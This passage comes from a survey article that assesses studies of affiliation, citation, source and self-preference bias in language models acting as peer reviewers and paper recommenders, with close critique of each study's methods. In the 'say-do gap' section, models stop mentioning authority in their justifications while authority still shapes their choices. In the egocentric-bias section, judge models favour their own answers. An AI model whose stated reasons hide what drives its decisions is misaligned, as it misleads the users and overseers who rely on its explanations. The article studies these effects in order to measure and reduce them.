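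### Changed decisions and other signs of status

Small score differences matter most near the acceptance threshold. For four of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set this threshold using papers without an author line, then added author lines. With Gemini, a higher-ranked institution moved 16.7% of the rejected papers above the threshold, compared with 10.3% for a lower-ranked one. Among accepted papers, 10.3% fell below the threshold with a higher-ranked institution and 17.5% with a lower-ranked one.

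The effect of rank is the difference between the two kinds of institution, about 6 or 7 percentage points here. The individual figures also include the effect of adding any author line. In the smaller DeepSeek model, for example, even a prestigious affiliation pushed 19.0% of accepted papers below the threshold, compared with 23.0% for a lower-ranked one.

The acceptance threshold is questionable. The team set it at the 31.7th percentile of each model's scores to match ICLR's 31.7% acceptance rate. Taken literally, this would reject about a third of the papers and accept the rest, roughly the reverse of what ICLR does. The number of changed decisions could be different with a stricter threshold.

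Other signs of status often had larger effects than the university. The team described the same author as having either 100 publications in top venues or none. When the institution was highly ranked and the papers had been accepted, GPT-4o mini gave the author a higher score with 100 publications in 42.9% of cases, and never gave a higher score with none. Every model gave the longer record the higher score more often than the empty one, although Ministral 8B did so in only 6% to 11% of cases.

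Seniority had a similar effect. Under the same conditions, Gemini scored a senior research leader above an undergraduate in 41.3% of cases and below in 4.8%. Llama 3.1 70B showed no preference, scoring each higher in 1.6% of cases.

These contrasts are extreme, since few real submissions involve a choice between an author with 100 top publications and one with none. They also test something slightly different from affiliation bias, because 100 top publications are direct evidence that the author is successful, whereas "MIT" has an effect only if the model already associates MIT with good research. The affiliation result is therefore better evidence of an association learned in training.

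The models showed no general preference for either gender. For accepted papers with authors at MIT, QwQ-32B gave women the higher score in 18.0% of comparisons and men in 12.2%. For rejected papers with authors at the University of Gondar, Gemini gave men the higher score in 19.0% of comparisons and women in 13.3%. Some models switched which gender they favoured between the two universities or between accepted and rejected papers.

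### University pairs in the same state

Howell and colleagues removed the differences in country by pairing Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. They removed the differences in name by using the same 40 invented names at all four universities.

They tested only the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, on ten articles published in the journal *PNAS* in early 2025. With each of five prompts, the model reviewed every paper 50 times for each combination of name and university, and 50 times without an author. This produced 80,500 responses per prompt, or 402,500 in total. In two prompts the model acted as an editor, scoring the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject it without review. In the other three it acted as a specialist reviewer, giving a score,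 writing comments and recommending whether to reject the paper.

A lower-prestige university reduced the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. On a score of 80, these would be losses of about 0.8 and 0.5 points. The editor's score fell in all three groups of sciences, by 0.5% in the physical, 1.1% in the biological and 1.7% in the social sciences.

The effects on decisions were weaker. The reviewer recommended rejection 6.7% of the time on average, and about 0.5 percentage points more often for papers from lower-prestige universities, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The editor's rejections hardly changed.

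Decisions had little room to change because *PNAS* had already accepted all ten papers. The model, acting as editor, rejected 10% of submissions, all in biology. Each paper made up a tenth of the sample, so the model probably rejected one biology paper nearly every time and the other nine almost never. More borderline papers might show larger effects.

Comparison with anonymous papers suggests that the bias is more of a bonus than a penalty. In the statistical model, a White man at Harvard or Stanford received an editor's score about 1.3% higher than an anonymous author. A lower-prestige university reduced the score by 1.0%, which still left a White man there about 0.3% above an anonymous author. Naming an unknown author therefore did not lower the score, unlike in Huber and colleagues' experiment with human reviewers.

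Howell and colleagues also tested many combinations of prestige, gender and race, which raises the risk of false alarms. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if no real effect exists. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard the more tests there are. The correction raised the p-value of one result for Black authors from 0.026 to 0.419.

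One combined effect of gender and university prestige on the reviewer's judgements did remain significant after correction. The gap between women and men was less favourable to women at the lower-prestige universities than at the higher-prestige ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. After correction, the gap wasn't significant within either group of universities, so the result doesn't establish that women at lower-prestige universities did worse than men there.

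The large number of responses makes the estimates for these ten papers precise, but it does not show that other papers would give the same result. Testing how far the finding generalizes would require more papers, universities and models rather than more repetitions of the same reviews.

### What the model assumes about a career

Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano from April 2025, invent CVs that may reveal the associations behind the penalty. The prompt gave only a name, a field and one of the four universities. They generated five CVs for each combination, 8,000 in total.

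In the invented careers, academics at lower-prestige universities had about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations than those at Harvard and Stanford (percentages converted from the team's regression results). They were also much less likely to have tenure, a permanent academic post. In reality, academics at lower-prestige universities are more likely to have tenure, so the model seems to have treated it as another sign of success.

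The CVs also differed by gender. The model gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Nationally, 53.7% of men and 40.8% of women in full-time teaching posts had tenure in 2022–23, so the model's rate was close to the national one for men but too low for women.

The prompt contained nothing about publications or tenure, so these differences must have come from the model. This is direct evidence that the model associates a university's name with traits of the people who work there, but weaker evidence that these associations lower review scores. The team used a different model for the CVs than for the reviews. A strong association may also have little effect on scores. Women's CVs had about 17% fewer publications than men's, but an author's gender changed the average review score by at most 0.2%.

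A stronger test would have the same model invent the CVs and review the papers, and would cover many more universities. If the universities with the least impressive CVs also received the lowest review scores, the two biases would at least be connected. Four universities are too few to tell whether the size of one bias predicts the size of the other.

### Economics papers and famous names

Economics suits such an audit because reviewers for many of its journals can see who the authors are. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had GPT-4o mini evaluate 30 papers, of which 27 came from journals of high, middle and low standing and three were written by an AI model. They varied the author's name and university to create 9,030 versions and had the model evaluate each version three times, for 27,090 evaluations in total.

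Papers by prominent authors, by men and by people at elite institutions received scores about 2% to 3% higher. On a scale from 0 to 10, a Harvard affiliation added 0.21 points to the model's estimate of whether a paper would get past a leading journal's first check. Papers from mid-ranking journals scored 3.84 points higher than papers from low-ranking ones, so the paper itself mattered far more than the affiliation. But when two papers are of similar quality, a small advantage can decide between them. An affiliation with Harvard, MIT or the London School of Economics added about 2 percentage points to the chance that the model would recommend accepting a paper with little or no revision.

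When the same paper was attributed to an author at an elite university, the model also predicted more citations, a better chance of a grant and a stronger case for tenure. The citation prediction could be accurate, since a paper may attract more citations when its author is famous. But the author's fame doesn't justify a higher quality score for identical text.

In a larger version of the study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 330 papers from 110 journals. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku from late 2024, Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024 and Gemma 3 27B from March 2025. Each paper appeared once anonymously, once under each of 20 names and once with each of six universities, which made 8,910 versions in total. This time the models gave each version a recommendation from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as it is).

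All four models rated papers higher when they came from MIT or Harvard than when they were anonymous. All except Claude also favoured famous economists. GPT-4o mini added 0.39 points for the top male economists, more than the difference between papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75.

Randomly generated names scored about the same as no name, so the models seem to have responded to fame and not just to the presence of an author. Three models rated the top female economists lower than the top male ones, but did not mark down random female names. This might be gender bias that appears only for prominent people, or the top women in the economics ranking used for the study may be less famous than the top men.

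The results were less consistent for universities outside the United States and Britain. Gemma rated papers from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Chulalongkorn University in Thailand and the University of Cape Town lower than anonymous ones. Claude marked down papers from Chulalongkorn in particular.

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested whether an author's fame affects how models score abstracts from five fields. They randomly assigned 100 well-known researchers to 1,000 abstracts and added invented CVs, either impressive or unimpressive, to another 500. Mixtral 8×7B (December 2023), Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (April 2024), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria.

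Unimpressive CVs changed the scores most consistently, followed by famous names. Impressive CVs had the weakest effect. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they know more about authors and institutions, but stress that the cause is unclear. This greater knowledge could explain the results for famous names, but less easily those for CVs, because the CVs describe the author in the prompt.

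Part of the detailed analysis may exaggerate the effects. Many abstracts had already received the top score, so the team looked for increases only among the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases only among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any change, so even adding irrelevant text that shifted scores at random would raise the lowest scores on average and lower the highest. A comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to this.

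### Audits that found little or no effect

One of the earliest audits found only a small effect. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, von Wedel and colleagues combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, accept or reject them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher-status and lower-status affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different papers and review systems. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old and read only the abstracts.

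Shen and colleagues used 200 published papers on organ transplants, 50 from each quarter of a journal ranking. Five open models predicted which quarter each paper came from: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a 14B DeepSeek R1 model. The newest dates from January 2025. Each paper appeared with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health or with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the ranking of institutions the team used. The differences between affiliations were not statistically significant in any model, although two came close (p = 0.054 and p = 0.08), and the team concluded that the models had no affiliation bias.

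The data are consistent with a small effect. In all five models, slightly more papers landed in the top half with the higher-ranked affiliation than with the lower-ranked one. Across the five models combined, the shares are 53.6% and 51.5%, and the difference of 2.1 percentage points is close to von Wedel and colleagues' result. The team's test could easily miss a difference this small because it treated the three versions of each paper as separate papers and ignored the order of the four quarters.

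The experiment was also a weak test of prestige bias. Walter Reed is a well-known military research centre, so a model may not treat it as obscure. The models placed most papers in the middle two quarters and chose the correct quarter only 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that can barely distinguish good papers from weak ones on this scale may not respond much to the author either, so its low bias is not a reason to trust its reviews.

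### Why the sizes differ

Three of these research projects tested GPT-4o mini, and their results show how much the apparent size of the bias depends on how it is measured. In *Justice in Judgment*, higher-ranked institutions won 15.3% of the comparisons for accepted papers and lost 6.2%. If each win was by one point, their average advantage was about 0.09 points, or 1.3% of a score of 7. Howell and colleagues found an advantage of about 1.0% in the editor's score, and the first economics audit found one of 2% to 3%. Expressed as percentages of the score, the results are much closer to one another than the headline figures are.

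Several differences between the audits could explain the remaining variation:

- **The contrast.** Harvard against a little-known university should produce a larger gap than two respected medical institutes. A Nobel-level name, which identifies one person, may matter more than a university with thousands of researchers.
- **The baseline.** Some audits compare two named authors, while others compare a named author with an anonymous one. The second comparison also includes any effect of having a name at all.
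- **The scale.** A score from 1 to 100 can register a shift of 1%. A choice between four quarters, or between accepting and rejecting, usually cannot.
- **The papers.** Status has more room to change a decision when a paper is near the border. Articles that a leading journal has already published are mostly far from it.
- **The model.** On the same ICLR papers and with the same instructions, the advantage for higher-ranked institutions ranged from half a percentage point in Llama 3.1 8B to almost 18 points in Gemini.

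Status bias may also depend on how much text the model sees, because a reviewer with only an abstract has less evidence about the work and might rely more on who wrote it. The audits do not show this pattern clearly. Von Wedel and colleagues used abstracts and found a small effect, while Gemini showed a large effect with full papers. But those audits also differ in model and method, so only an experiment that tested the same model on abstracts and on full papers could show whether the amount of text matters.

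These figures also can't show whether models are more or less biased than people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Huber and colleagues' experiment, because their models reviewed published papers, while Huber's human reviewers read an unpublished manuscript that may have needed more work. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers assess their ten papers. A fair comparison would give models and people the same manuscripts and author lines.

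### What newer models might do

The models whose ratings of papers appear above all date from March 2025 or earlier, and many are small or inexpensive versions. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and their status bias could be weaker or stronger. It could be weaker because a model that understands a paper better may rely less on the author line, or because post-training may discourage it from using such details. It could be stronger because the model may have more information about the author.

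A paper's writing style, apart from its scientific content, can still affect how newer models judge it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in 2026, on papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models preferred writing associated with native English speakers by ratios of 6.8, 4.3 and 2.2 respectively, where 1 means no preference. Adding cautious phrases to confidently written versions lowered the scores from all three models.

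Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly more closely than they agreed with one another (0.882 compared with 0.835), so good agreement with people does not guarantee that a model ignores how a paper is written. The experiment did not vary the authors' institutions, so it does not show whether the same models favour famous universities. But writing style can depend on where an author learned English, so a model could disadvantage some researchers even when it never sees their names.

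## Status and popularity in the papers models recommend

A model can influence whose work gets read even when it isn't reviewing papers. Researchers ask models to suggest references, and some search tools use a model to choose which papers to show. This creates a risk of popularity bias, a tendency to recommend well-known items more often than their relevance or quality justifies.

Two causes can produce the same list of famous papers. A model that answers from memory is more likely to recall papers that its training text mentions often. A model that chooses from a list of candidates may favor papers with signs of authority, such as a leading journal or a high citation count. A search tool could help only with the first problem, and hiding citation counts could help only with the second.

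### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, had GPT-4 suggest references, without web access, for 166 machine-learning papers that came out after its training data ended. Its suggestions resembled the papers' actual references but leaned more towards highly cited work. They also tended to be more recent and to have fewer authors and shorter titles. A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), again found that models consistently favoured highly cited papers.

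*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) audited ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing, and Naser confirmed 40,529 of them in scholarly databases. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with between 50 and 100 for the median paper in these fields.

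This comparison exaggerates the bias. In one set of prompts, the models had to name the "most important and influential papers" on a topic, and in another, the most significant recent advances, so even an unbiased expert would have skipped the typical paper. The models also had to cite only papers they were confident exist, which favours famous ones. In a further set of prompts, they picked from a list of candidates. The medians appear to include these picks, so they may partly reflect which papers were on the lists.

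Human choices in the same situation are a better baseline. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models write replacements citing real papers. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as human choices of the same type. The gap was much smaller when the new sentence disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the author's own, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did. Because the prompts didn't ask for influential work, these results are stronger evidence of popularity bias than Naser's medians.

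### Only real references count

Models invent many references, and researchers can look up citation counts only for papers that exist. If models reproduce famous papers more accurately, the references that turn out to be real will look more famous than the full set of references the models attempted.

Suppose a model tries to name 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous ones right but only 20% of the obscure ones. Removing the incorrect references leaves 45 famous papers and 10 obscure ones. About 82% of the confirmed references are then famous, although the model tried to name equal numbers of each.

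Some evidence suggests that famous papers are more likely to remain when invented references are excluded. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the references models repeated most across runs were well-known papers, such as U-Net in computer vision, while invented references varied much more. The share of invented references rose from about 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A count of real references therefore includes few new papers, which have had little time to collect citations.

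Naser's audit also excluded many real papers that the models had described slightly wrong. Near-matches made up 58.3% of the unconfirmed references. Naser had another model check 75 of them, and 71 were genuine. At that rate, the medians leave out about 16,000 real papers. If these are less famous than the confirmed ones, the medians are too high.

Selection probably explains only part of this. If it explained everything, we would expect the models that fail most often to have the most famous confirmed references, because only their references to the best-known papers would be confirmed. Naser found nearly the opposite. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had the fewest unconfirmed references (11.4% and 23.3%) and the two highest medians, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most (56.8%) and the second-lowest median. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest share of references found in the database used by Liu and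 colleagues, and also the largest citation gap. The two GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-V3.2 may make fewer mistakes because they keep to famous papers.

The distinction matters for explaining the bias but less for its effect on readers, because a reader who deletes the invented references from a model's list is left with the famous papers either way.

### When the prompt shows signs of authority

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, put the candidate papers in the prompt so that models did not have to recall them. They wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for each question. The prompt gave each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. An author's h-index is the largest number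 h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.

The titles and abstracts stayed the same in three versions of each list:

- The **original** version showed the true information about authors, venues and citations.
- The **flipped** version swapped this information between high-authority and low-authority papers. For example, a paper on sentiment analysis with 767 citations, from a leading conference, traded places with one that had 60 citations and came from a minor venue.
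- The **boosted** version gave middling papers an inflated record. In one case, the highest h-index among the authors rose from 4 to 77 and the citation count from 22 to 110.

The table shows how often each model's recommendation differed from the one it gave for the original list.

| Model | Changed when flipped | Changed when boosted |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
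| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% |

The three large commercial models at the top of the table changed their recommendations least when the information was flipped. They answered without extended reasoning, and using it might have changed the result.

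Jinadu and colleagues attribute every change to authority, but some must be random. The team ran the models on their default settings, which usually make word choice partly random, and did not measure how often a recommendation changed when the prompt stayed the same.

Comparing the kinds of papers the models chose avoids this problem. High-authority papers received 52.1% of recommendations in the original version but only 32.5% when they carried the records of weaker papers. Low-authority papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation affects both versions alike, so it cannot explain a shift in one direction. The swap must therefore have changed at least 19.6% of recommendations, about half the headline figure.

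Boosting had a much weaker effect, raising the share of recommendations that went to middling papers only from 20.8% to 22.8%. Models chose the boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and the three commercial models chose them slightly less often than chance. Inflating a paper's record seems to help it little when strong competitors keep their own records. Swapping is a harsher test because it also takes credentials away from the papers that models would otherwise recommend.

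In a pilot, three small models chose among ten entries with the same title and abstract but different credentials. Venue influenced their choices most, followed by the authors' h-indices and the citation count, while affiliation had almost no influence. This result is compatible with the affiliation bias found in audits of model reviewers, because the university was often the only sign of status in those prompts, whereas here it competed with more direct signs of academic success.

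### The gap between explanations and choices

Jinadu and colleagues also tested whether instructions could stop models from relying on authority. In a mild version, they told models to ignore authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. In a stronger version, they also told models to ignore publication venues and judge only the abstract. The models wrote a short justification for each choice, and the team searched these justifications for words related to authority.

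| Instruction | Justifications that mention authority | Choices changed when flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by 24.0 percentage points but changed choices by only 12.9 points. The team calls this difference the say-do gap. It is a form of hidden bias because authority still affects the choice after mostly disappearing from the explanation. Someone who checked only the justifications would think the instruction had worked much better than it did.

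Random changes make the gap look larger than it is, because no instruction about authority would remove them. The boosted version's rate of about 21% is a rough upper limit on how common random changes are, since it also includes any effect of boosting. If 21 points of each flipped rate were random, the part due to authority would fall from about 23 points to 10, a drop of 55%. Mentions fell by 76%, so there would still be a smaller gap.

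The word search is also imprecise because it counted terms such as "impactful" and "recent", which may describe a paper's content or date instead of its prestige. Mentions of authority are also a poor guide to how much the swap affects an individual model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned authority about twice as often as GPT-5.4 (17.5% compared with 8.3%), although the swap affected the two almost equally.

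### Shared favourites without visible status

Hiding signs of authority may not lead models to select a wider variety of papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, real titles and abstracts with invented authors and random publication years, but no venues or citation counts. In each trial, a model saw 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120 and could cite up to ten. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random.

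The models also tended to favour the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. When the team reworded the titles and abstracts and retested one model, its favourites hardly changed, so it was responding to the content and not to particular phrases. Papers on core methods did better than applied work.

Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them completed 41 of the group's 53 tasks. The models may have absorbed a consensus about which kinds of papers get cited, or they may have similar ideas of what a citable paper looks like. Alemohammad and colleagues do not determine which. Their results show that models concentrate on a few papers, which is not quite popularity bias because those papers need not be the ones people cite most.

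### Gender, race and country

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether an author's gender affects which references a model selects. The experiment used 660 articles from 22 fields and papers that each article had cited, and replaced the cited papers' authors with invented men or women. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then picked the most relevant papers from lists with different proportions of male and female authors.

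When the lists were evenly split between men and women, no model showed a significant preference. In uneven lists, GPT-4o favoured men, selecting papers by a male minority about 9% more often than the same papers by a female minority. The two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list, which would add to men's advantage in fields where they already write most of the papers. It is unclear why GPT-4o's preference for men would disappear in balanced lists, so the result may depend on the study's design.

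Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found less evidence of bias. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, then compared the names with lists compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. The models did not name significantly more men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries than the lists did. All three named slightly more scholars from developing countries, though this could be due to chance.

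Models that match the comparison lists are not necessarily fair, because citation counts can reflect earlier discrimination. The racial comparison is uncertain because the team used software to guess race from names, and different programs often disagreed.

A model could also give researchers in lower-income countries little visibility because it has retained too little of their work, even if it has no preference for researchers elsewhere. Naser cites an earlier audit in which models invented more than 80% of references when the prompt concerned lower-income countries.

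Models seem less likely than people to cite work by a paper's own authors or their collaborators. Liu and colleagues found that people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases examined, while models chose such work in 0.5% to 1.6%. But the prompts gave the citing paper's title without naming its authors, so the models had little chance to favour them or their collaborators. Some of the human citations are also legitimate, since researchers often build on their own earlier work.

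### When a newcomer asks for the standard works

If a new doctoral student asks a model for the standard works in reinforcement learning, citation counts are directly relevant, because standard works are the ones people in the field rely on. Jinadu and colleagues agree that using authority would not be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. A list with a median of 1,000 citations might be right for this student.

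Tian and colleagues tested a similar request, in which a user who wanted to understand a field asked for 50 papers. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than a list of important papers, and the team rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited work, although they state the opposite in their abstract. Neither conclusion is secure, because the team chose the important papers partly by citation count, which raised that list's average, and discarded any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations, which raised the average for the recommendations. Accuracy was the more pressing problem for a newcomer, since even the best model got only 20% of its recommendations right.

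A request for standard works does not justify using every sign of status. If two papers are equally central to a field, a model has no reason to favor one because of its authors' gender or university. How much citations matter also depends on the request. If the student next asks which paper addresses a narrow technical problem, the best one may have only 12 citations.

Many of the questions in Jinadu and colleagues' experiment fall between these cases. They ask for the "best" or "most effective" methods, and an abstract rarely shows whether a method worked well for other people. A respected venue or frequent citation is some evidence that it did, so a model that changes its recommendation when this information changes may be acting reasonably. This reasoning doesn't apply under the strong instruction, which explicitly rules out such evidence. Even there, flipping the information changed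 recommendations about 10 percentage points more often than boosting did, and random variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

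## Telling inherited biases from the model's own

Models that favour famous authors or highly cited papers resemble the people whose text they learned from. Other habits, such as choosing an answer because its label is "C", have no obvious human counterpart. The difference matters because cleaning up the training text can remove a bias only if the text causes it.

A bias should pass three tests before anyone calls it inherited:

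1. People show the same bias when they do the same task.
2. The model's training text contains the bias.
3. Changing that text changes the bias.

No single test can show whether a model inherited a bias from human writers. A model and a person can have the same bias for unrelated reasons. A corpus of trillions of words contains traces of almost every prejudice and its opposite, so finding a bias there proves little. Retraining on altered text can show that the text affects the bias, but a model trained on human text can also learn a preference that the writers never had.

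Human reviewers have shown affiliation bias in several peer-review experiments, but not in all. The evidence that training text contains this bias is indirect. For example, the wording of ICLR reviews changed when the conference hid authors' names. Nobody has tested whether models inherit the bias by rewriting the text about universities and retraining a model on it. Itzhak and colleagues provide the closest evidence, having traced other biases mainly to pretraining, but they did not alter the pretraining text. So it is reasonable to suspect that affiliation bias is inherited, but no experiment has established it. The evidence for inheritance is stronger for stereotypes about social groups, because models trained on different text have shown different amounts of bias.

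### Criticism from the appendix

Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) found in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* that AI reviewers draw on the appendix, the supplementary material after the references, much more than human reviewers did until recently. They had two GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 800 papers from four recent conferences, and compared the results with human reviews of earlier papers, for 2,000 papers in all. A model then identified which section each criticism came from. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of the criticisms in human reviews for ICLR 2021 to 2024.

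Most of these criticisms also involved the main text. Only 14.2% of the models' criticisms were based on the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% of the human ones. The models often compared the two parts, for instance pointing out that a setting in the appendix did not match an equation in the main text. Such comparisons can be useful, and the team did not assess whether the criticisms were correct. The models' papers also had longer appendices (at least 15 pages, compared with at least 10), but this could hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

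The models probably did not learn this habit from human reviews. GPT-5 drew on the appendix for less than 30% of its criticisms, while the two GPT-6 models did so for about 60% to 70%. Human reviewers showed no similar shift before these models came out, so a change in training is a more likely cause. Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model trained to be thorough and specific easily finds things to criticize in an appendix, which is usually longer and less polished than the main text.

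### Source bias

Dai and colleagues define source bias as the tendency of retrieval systems to rank machine-written text above human-written text. A test for this bias is fair only if the two texts have a similar meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) therefore used collections in which every document had a human original and a version rewritten by Llama 2. They tested dense retrievers, which turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by how well their lists match the query's.

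The retriever Contriever initially favoured human-written text. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, its top result was a correct human-written document for 27.7% of queries and a correct machine-written one for 22.7%. The preference reversed in a version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries for which people had marked the relevant passages, where the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers differed in which kind of text they favoured before this training, but favoured machine-written text after it.

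In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 13 retrievers and 14 datasets and offered an explanation. Passages that people marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and their words were slightly more specific. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward these features will also reward machine-written text.

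Other features of a text may matter more than its predictability. In Huang and colleagues' data, the correlation between a passage's predictability and its ranking score was only about 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance.

A model can acquire a bias from human data without copying it from humans. Source bias changes with the training examples, but it does not seem to be a human preference. The people who labelled MS MARCO were looking for relevant answers, not machine-written ones. In a related experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues, people preferred human writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that people chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 36% of the time, while five language models did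 so 77% to 95% of the time.

### Egocentric bias

A judge has an egocentric bias if it prefers its own answers or those of related models. This is narrower than a general preference for machine-written text. In Laurito's experiment, the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, which allowed Żatuchin to separate the two preferences. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge favored machine-written text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models date from 2024 or earlier.

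Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer and older models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the researchers compared only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

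Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one by another model. It saw the pair in both orders, and the team counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the model chose between two answers by other models, one of which the team had designated in advance. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

bias = share choosing its own answer − share choosing the designated answer

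| Model | Own answer | Designated answer | Bias (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference, so self-preference is not a general property of language models.

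The method cannot show that a model recognises its own work, because a model biased toward short answers will tend to write them and also to choose them, whoever wrote them. The baseline doesn't remove this effect because it contains none of the model's own answers. The answers in each pair may also be less equal than they look, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer.

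Other experiments produced conflicting results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points above other models' work, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. According to Żatuchin's summary, the apparent self-preference disappeared on three of four scoring criteria after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. The size and direction of the bias depend on what the comparison controls for.

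People also favour themselves and their own groups, so egocentric bias resembles a human one. But most human text expresses no preference for one model's answers over another's. A model might instead learn a general habit of favouring itself and apply it to whatever identity it is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this possibility. In about 65.6% of match-ups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the higher rating to the candidate or technology that matched the identity they had been given. No experiment has tested whether changing the training text would remove the habit.

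### Do model reviewers favour machine-written papers?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism towards model-assisted papers in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviews written with a model's help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of about 0.38 points looks like favouritism.

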